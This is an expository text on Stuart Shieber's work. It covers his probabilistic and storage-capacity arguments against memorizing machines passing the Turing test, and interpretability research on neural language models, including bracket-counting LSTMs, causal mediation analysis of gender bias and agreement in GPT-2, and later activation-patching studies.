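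Such a machine should fail at least k/2 of the tests on average. To pass, it must fail fewer than k/4, which is half that number. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that a count falls so far below its average. If the average is μ and the count falls short by a fraction δ of it, the chance is less than e^(−μδ²/2). Setting μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2 shows that the machine's chance of passing is less than e^(−k/16).

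| Number of tests (k) | False-positive bound from the formula | Figure Shieber printed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 10²⁷ |

The printed figure for 300 tests is wrong by a factor of about 70, and it also appears in a shorter version of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). Shieber added that at this rate one could test all of humanity and expect no false positives, but the formula gives nearly sixty among eight billion people. The error does not weaken the argument, because 369 tests are enough to reach 1 in 10¹⁰.

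The assumption of random sampling matters more. The bound holds if the judge draws sequences uniformly and independently from the whole range of possibilities, which human judges don't do. Shieber pointed out that a judge who adapts each question to earlier answers could, in theory, catch an impostor sooner. But judges who all open with small talk about the weather sample only a small part of the range, and they can't use the formula to draw conclusions about the rest. Shieber presented the interactive proof as an analogy for the Turing test, not a mathematical description of it.

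The analogy also explains some practical weaknesses of the test. An interactive proof convinces only the questioner, since an onlooker cannot know whether the questions were random and secret. A published transcript has the same weakness, because the judge may have kept to subjects that the program handles well. Shieber called this the "cooked demo" and said it had made many researchers in his field wary of transcripts. Running two tests at once is also risky, because a six-line program can pass both by relaying each judge's messages to the other.

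### How much a machine could memorize

Random sampling rules out lucky typists, but Block's machine would still pass because it has the general capacity. To exclude it, Shieber compared the storage it needs with the storage available. Memorizing only the conversations in a particular sample takes space proportional to their length, but memorizing half of all possible conversations takes space that grows exponentially with length. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. A machine with N bits of storage can therefore memorize conversations of only about log₂ N characters.

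Shieber took N to be the storage capacity of the universe. He assumed one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ meters, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary structure of space to break down. The part of the universe that could have affected any one place since the Big Bang has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic meters, so it holds at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm of N comes to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

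An error in the estimate would change the result little, because the result depends on the estimate's logarithm. If the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would rise to about 4,000 characters, still less than five minutes of speech. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that his machine's tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber replied that, under current physics, a region's surface area bounds the information it can hold, however finely matter divides. That bound lowers the estimate for the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

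The calculation's remaining weakness was that it relied on the age of the universe, which might have been different. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, removed this assumption by using the speed of light. Recalculating by the 2007 method gives a limit of 36.6 seconds, but a machine as large as the universe could not fetch an answer from its far side during the conversation. If the conversation lasts 36.6 seconds, any useful storage must lie within about 36.6 light-seconds. A store of that size can support only 27.2 seconds of conversation, which shrinks the useful region again. Repeating the calculation soon gives a stable limit of about 27 seconds, whatever the age of the universe.

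A more realistic machine, with a store one mile in radius holding a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, would last only 5.6 seconds. In a 2015 blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber wrote that, on the basis of physical law alone, a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". That fits this machine better than the general limit, which is about 27 seconds, or 18 under the surface-area rule. All of these times are far shorter than the five minutes Turing had in mind.

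Shieber wrote that his argument "does not demonstrate that the Turing Test is sufficient" and that some other objection might succeed. He did not try to refute John Searle, who holds that no system can be intelligent merely by manipulating symbols, because he found the claim "too woolly to argue against". A reader who accepts all of Shieber's calculations can still deny that a compact machine that converses well is intelligent. Block's defenders can also reply that Block was making a point about the concept of intelligence, which requires only a logically possible machine. Shieber conceded that point, but his answer still matters to anyone who wants to know what to conclude about a machine that actually exists.

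### Whether a table could be intelligent

Shieber accepted Block's claim that a memorizing machine would be unintelligent, but argued that nobody could build one. McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, assumed for the sake of argument that such a machine could exist and questioned whether it would be unintelligent.

Shieber first insisted on considering the table at its full size. Even if a judge may type only 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, and the table for an hour's conversation needs about 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰ entries. He ruled out shortcuts, because a program with enough of them to pass the test would no longer be a simple table. He also excluded a table written by many actors, because it would be a recording of their thoughts.

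McDermott then supposed that cognitive scientists had written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and runs for exactly one hour. Software that speeds up other programs often computes results in advance. Here it could compute Aunt Bertha's reply to every first message the judge might type, then do the same for every second message, and so on, until only an enormous list of conditions and replies remained, which is Block's table. Each step leaves the behavior unchanged, and McDermott saw no plausible step at which the program would lose its intelligence. He argued that if the original program has beliefs, so does the table.

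A defender of Block has a good answer. To compute the reply to a message in advance, the software must run the model of Aunt Bertha on that message, so the thinking may happen while the table is being made. The table would then record the model's thoughts, just as the other table recorded the actors'. McDermott considered the transformations mindless, but that describes the rules for rewriting the program, not necessarily the work of producing the replies. His argument does show that the claim that the table is stupid needs a defense, which Block's readers had rarely asked for. The argument also depends on a computer model of a mind being possible. McDermott did not intend it as support for the Turing test, whose influence on AI research he thought was mostly bad.

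### Language models and the test

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, cites Jones and Bergen (2025) as holding that large language models have passed the Turing test, and notes that the AI researcher Gary Marcus disputes this. Rapaport thinks the question is badly put, because there are many Turing-like tests with different rules and judges. He distinguishes credulous judges, who hold an ordinary friendly conversation, from incredulous ones, who know the field and probe for weaknesses. He argues that language models have clearly satisfied credulous judges but have not won general acceptance from incredulous ones.

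The distinction also describes the problem in Boston, where the rule against trickery forced every judge to be credulous. Turing wanted less demanding judges than Rapaport's experts. He said in a 1952 broadcast that the jury should not be expert about machines, and his 1950 prediction concerned an "average interrogator". By that standard, the test is no longer the distant goal it was when Shieber compared it to flight in the Renaissance. Shieber's account of how progress would come has held up well, since the systems that reached this goal came from general research on language and learning, not from Loebner Prize entries.

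Shieber's formula can also be applied to these systems, though this is an inference from his work. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A pure memorizing machine of that size could cover about 44 characters of conversation, or nine words. A language model that can converse without restriction for five minutes therefore cannot be looking up a stored reply to everything the judge might have said, so Block's objection in its original form gives no reason to dismiss the model.

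This inference doesn't rule out a model that memorizes many common exchanges and combines them with other methods, and a judge who asks only common questions would have trouble noticing. Searle's objection applies to a language model as much as it did to earlier programs. Rapaport holds that how a system produces its answers is irrelevant to whether it passes, and that a verdict of intelligence depends on the judge's response. Block would disagree, and even Shieber's defense of the test relies partly on one fact about the inside of the machine, its limited storage. To learn what else is inside, researchers have to examine the network itself.

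## Neural language models: what they learn and how they work

### From word counts to neural networks

Shieber worked on learning language from data long before neural networks dominated the field. In 1992, when most of his papers concerned grammar, he presented a paper to speech-recognition researchers on reconciling "abstract structure and concrete data", according to his curriculum vitae. Statistical language models of that period estimated the probability of the next word by counting how often short word sequences occurred in a body of text. Many good word combinations never occur in the text, a weakness that Lillian Lee's thesis addressed.

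His later uses of statistics were practical. He, Rebecca Nesson and Alexander Rush added probabilities to a synchronous grammar and trained it on translated proceedings of the European Parliament. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, the grammar outperformed the word-based and phrase-based translation systems of 2006. In 2007, he and Rani Nelken used a language model to expand abbreviated typing.

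In 2017 Shieber, Rush and Sam Wiseman tested neural networks that write a document from database records. The text was fluent but fell well short of human writing, and on some measures a program that filled in fixed templates did better. In 2018 they built a system that learned its own templates, partly because ordinary neural generators are hard to interpret and control.

Shieber began studying interpretation as a subject in itself when he started working with Yonatan Belinkov. In 2019 they worked with Rush and others on systems that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. On popular datasets, a system can do fairly well while ignoring the first sentence, because the second contains accidental clues to the answer. Training that discouraged this shortcut improved results on nine of twelve other datasets.

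### Counting brackets

Researchers can test what a network has learned by training it on an artificial language whose rules are fully known. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used languages made of brackets in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*. Mirac Suzgun, the first author, was then a Harvard undergraduate, and Shieber was the last of the four authors.

They compared three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. The simplest kind recalculates the whole list at every step. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network also has memory cells, with learned gates that control what it adds and erases. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates but no separate cells. The main experiments used networks with only three to eight units.

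The easiest language consisted of balanced round brackets, such as "(())()". After each symbol, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next, and one mistake made the whole sequence count as wrong. The team trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 2 to 50 symbols, then tested them on 5,000 new sequences of the same lengths and 5,000 of 52 to 100 symbols. They ran each experiment ten times.

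A single counter is enough for this task. It goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and a closing bracket is possible whenever the count is above zero. Counting fails when the language has both round and square brackets that must nest properly. The counts are the same after "([" and "[(", but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second. The network has to keep track of the order of the brackets, which a stack records and a set of counters does not.

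The difficulty might have come simply from having more kinds of bracket. To test this, the team included languages in which different kinds may cross, as in "([)]", so one counter per kind is enough. For two kinds, they drew the sequences from the same grammar as the nested language and changed only the correct answers. The table gives the median percentage of long sequences each network got right.

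| Language | Memory needed | Simple network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | one counter | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Two kinds, free to cross | two counters | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Six kinds, free to cross | six counters | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Two kinds, properly nested | a stack | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The best of the ten LSTMs got only 48% of the short sequences right on the nested language. The LSTMs' success with the other languages came from counting. In an LSTM trained on six kinds of bracket, six of the eight memory cells rose and fell with the number of open brackets of each kind. A network with a single unit could learn the language with only one kind of bracket.

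The failure matters because Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be made from a language of nested brackets by replacing symbols and filtering by a regular pattern, the same two operations that Shieber used on Swiss German. Two kinds of bracket are enough, because short sequences of them can represent any other kinds. For example, "((", "([", "[(" and "[[" can stand for four kinds of opening bracket.

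The experiment does not prove that LSTMs cannot handle nested brackets. The networks were very small, and a network may fail to learn something under one training method that it could represent in principle. The results also depended heavily on the test. When the team tested a four-unit LSTM only on the last closing bracket of each nested sequence, it often got every answer right, but its memory cells suggested that it was using a complicated form of counting.

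### Measuring the effect of one component

Plotting every memory cell is feasible for a network with eight units, but the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.56 billion parameters. A plot also cannot show that a network uses the information it contains. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) addressed both problems by changing parts of the network and measuring the result. Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and Belinkov were equal first authors, and Shieber was the last of nine authors.

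Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug then has an indirect effect on the illness through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else. Vig and colleagues treated the input text as the drug and a part of the network as the aspirin. The parts were neurons, which are single numbers in the network's internal representation of a word, and attention heads, which control how much the network draws on each earlier word.

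Their example was the prompt "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", written here as y. GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y(nurse) was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y(man) was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

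To find the direct effect, they changed the word but held one component at the value it had for "nurse". To find the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and gave the component the value it would have had for "man":

direct effect = y(man, component as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, component as for man) / y(nurse) − 1

They averaged each effect over many prompts. A researcher can run the same sentence through a network as often as needed, whereas a medical trial cannot give the same patient two treatments under identical conditions.

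The total effect measures more than stereotyping. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse" but had a ratio of 13.1 after "man" would have a total effect of 12.1, only because it has learned that "man" usually goes with "he".

### How few components carried the effect

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, giving 2,873 prompts. To study attention heads, they used two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. In these sentences, the intervention changed "she" to "he".

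They tested five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. On Winobias, the total effect rose from 0.12 in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest. On the professions dataset, it ranged from 97 to 225 with no steady trend, though the largest model again had the highest value. A network with random weights had almost no effect on either dataset, so the effects come from training.

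In the 117-million-parameter version, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on Winobias as changing all of them, and the first six the selection method picked were in the middle layers. Changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect on the professions as changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Vig and colleagues called the bias sparse, but many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect, so a small group could match the total partly because the others cancelled each other out.

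Filtering the examples also increased the effects. For the main Winobias results, the team removed examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 examples for the 117-million-parameter model and raised its average effect from 0.115 to 0.249, and the team reported both averages.

Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed similar patterns in their attention heads. Results for BERT, which fills in missing words, depended on how the team scored the possible answers. The main measure allowed only two genders. The team separately tested "person" and "they", but could not tell the singular "they" from the plural. They concluded that the models had not learned a distinct gender-neutral reference.

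### Subject-verb agreement

The same method can locate grammatical knowledge. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Matthew Finlayson, Aaron Mueller and colleagues studied how a network chooses between "approves" and "approve" after a phrase such as "the mother behind the cars". Finlayson and Mueller were joint first authors, Shieber was fourth of six, and Belinkov was last.

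They generated 300 prompts for each of several sentence structures. The intervention switched the subject between singular and plural, and they measured the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. When subject and verb were adjacent, the total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, far above the figures for gender. This is expected, since correct English requires a strong preference for one verb form. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects. Nouns between subject and verb weakened the preference, while adverbs strengthened it, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

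The indirect effects followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after the subject, the influence of the most important neurons grew toward the last layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the influence peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues took this as evidence of two mechanisms for agreement. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns, but XLNet had only one. XLNet learns from sentences in many shuffled word orders, which may explain the difference, though the team did not test this by retraining a model.

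In one of GPT-2's upper layers, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of their important neurons. Attention heads, which had been informative about gender, gave no consistent results for agreement.

In the paper, Finlayson and colleagues warn that popularizing their method could complicate the work of people who need finer distinctions. Its measure compares two outcomes, which suits grammatical number in English because number has two values, but often doesn't suit questions of fairness. Shieber has no known public statement on AI safety, risk or governance.

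### The method on newer models

The models in these two papers are now outdated, but the method has spread widely. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit the 2020 paper with popularizing causal work on what happens inside neural networks. Mueller and Belinkov, who co-wrote the survey, had worked on the earlier papers, so this is partly a judgment on their own research. The survey also points out that a concept people can recognize often corresponds to a combination of many neurons, which a search through single neurons will miss.

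Researchers now usually call the technique activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts it for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher records a value inside the network while the network processes the first prompt, then inserts it at the same place during the second. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the inserted value was enough to cause the shift.

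A well-chosen pair of prompts can also show what kind of information a component carries. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines how a model keeps track of pairs. Suppose one prompt pairs Ann with tea and then Ben with coffee, another reverses the order of the pairs, and both ask about Ann, so the right answer is always tea. If putting a head's output from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "coffee", the head was carrying the position "first pair", not the word "tea". Two heads in the earliest layer had most of this effect, while retrieving the word later involved heads across several layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies similar scores to the attention heads of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models.

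Later work on agreement broadly supports the finding about shared neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with up to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences, then switched those units off rather than using mediation analysis. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they switched off random units. Subject-verb agreement shared more units with other kinds of agreement, such as that in "these books", than with unrelated phenomena. But the drop in accuracy ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek, so in some models these units matter little or others can replace them.

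The evidence on gender bias is more mixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that in Llama-7B the twenty heads whose removal mattered most were spread across all layers. A small number of heads may still account for much of the bias in Llama-7B, but they are not concentrated in the middle layers as they are in GPT-2. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports the largest differences on Winobias sentences in only two layers, including the first.

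Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found clusters of heads in Qwen models that attended to stereotyped words when the model gave a stereotyped answer. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the type of answer from the model's internal states. The probes worked well even in layers with little biased attention, which suggests that the bias is not confined to a few heads. But probes can detect information that the model never uses, the weakness that led Vig and colleagues to mediation analysis, so this result does not establish that those layers influence the answer.

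### The dispute over interactions

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". Patching establishes that a particular change altered the output, but researchers disagree about whether the size of the effect measures the patched component's importance.

A researcher can patch in two directions. One is to insert a component's changed value into the original run and see how far the output moves, as Vig and colleagues did. The other is to put the original value into the changed run and see how much of the effect disappears. The two results agree if the component works independently of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the difference between them, called the interaction:

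interaction = effect lost by removing the component − effect gained by inserting it

Mueller is one of the authors here too, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped to develop the method.

The difference can be large. In a standard test, GPT-2 must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Inserting one head's value from this sentence into a run with unrelated names raised the score for the right name by 2.575. Removing the same head's value from the normal run lowered the score by 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 by one measure and twelfth by the other. Some heads that detect repeated names rank high when removed but have almost no effect when inserted alone, because they work only if other heads are also active.

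Groups of components behave even less predictably. Disabling the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for this task lowered the score by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the 26 heads disabled, the other 118 pushed the model toward the wrong name, so disabling them too raised the score.

Vig and colleagues had checked for interactions among their attention heads, found them small and assumed there were none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that this was reasonable for Winobias because interactions grow with the difference between the two inputs, and changing "she" to "he" barely alters the sentence. They also compared how the two directions rank the heads, using a correlation where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement in the smallest standard GPT-2, but 0.603 for a gender-bias task from Vig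 and colleagues and 0.15 for the names task in a larger GPT-2.

These figures concern attention heads, but the 2020 paper already contained signs of strong interaction among neurons. In the 117-million-parameter model, the separate effects of all neurons on the professions added up to 4.0, but changing them together had an effect of 112.3. A neuron's individual score is therefore weak evidence of its effect in combination with others.

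Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring interactions and using them as evidence, rather than abandoning the method or trying to remove interactions from the scores. A large interaction is a sign that a component's role depends on the prompt or on other components. A complete account would require testing every combination of components, which is impossible for models of current size.
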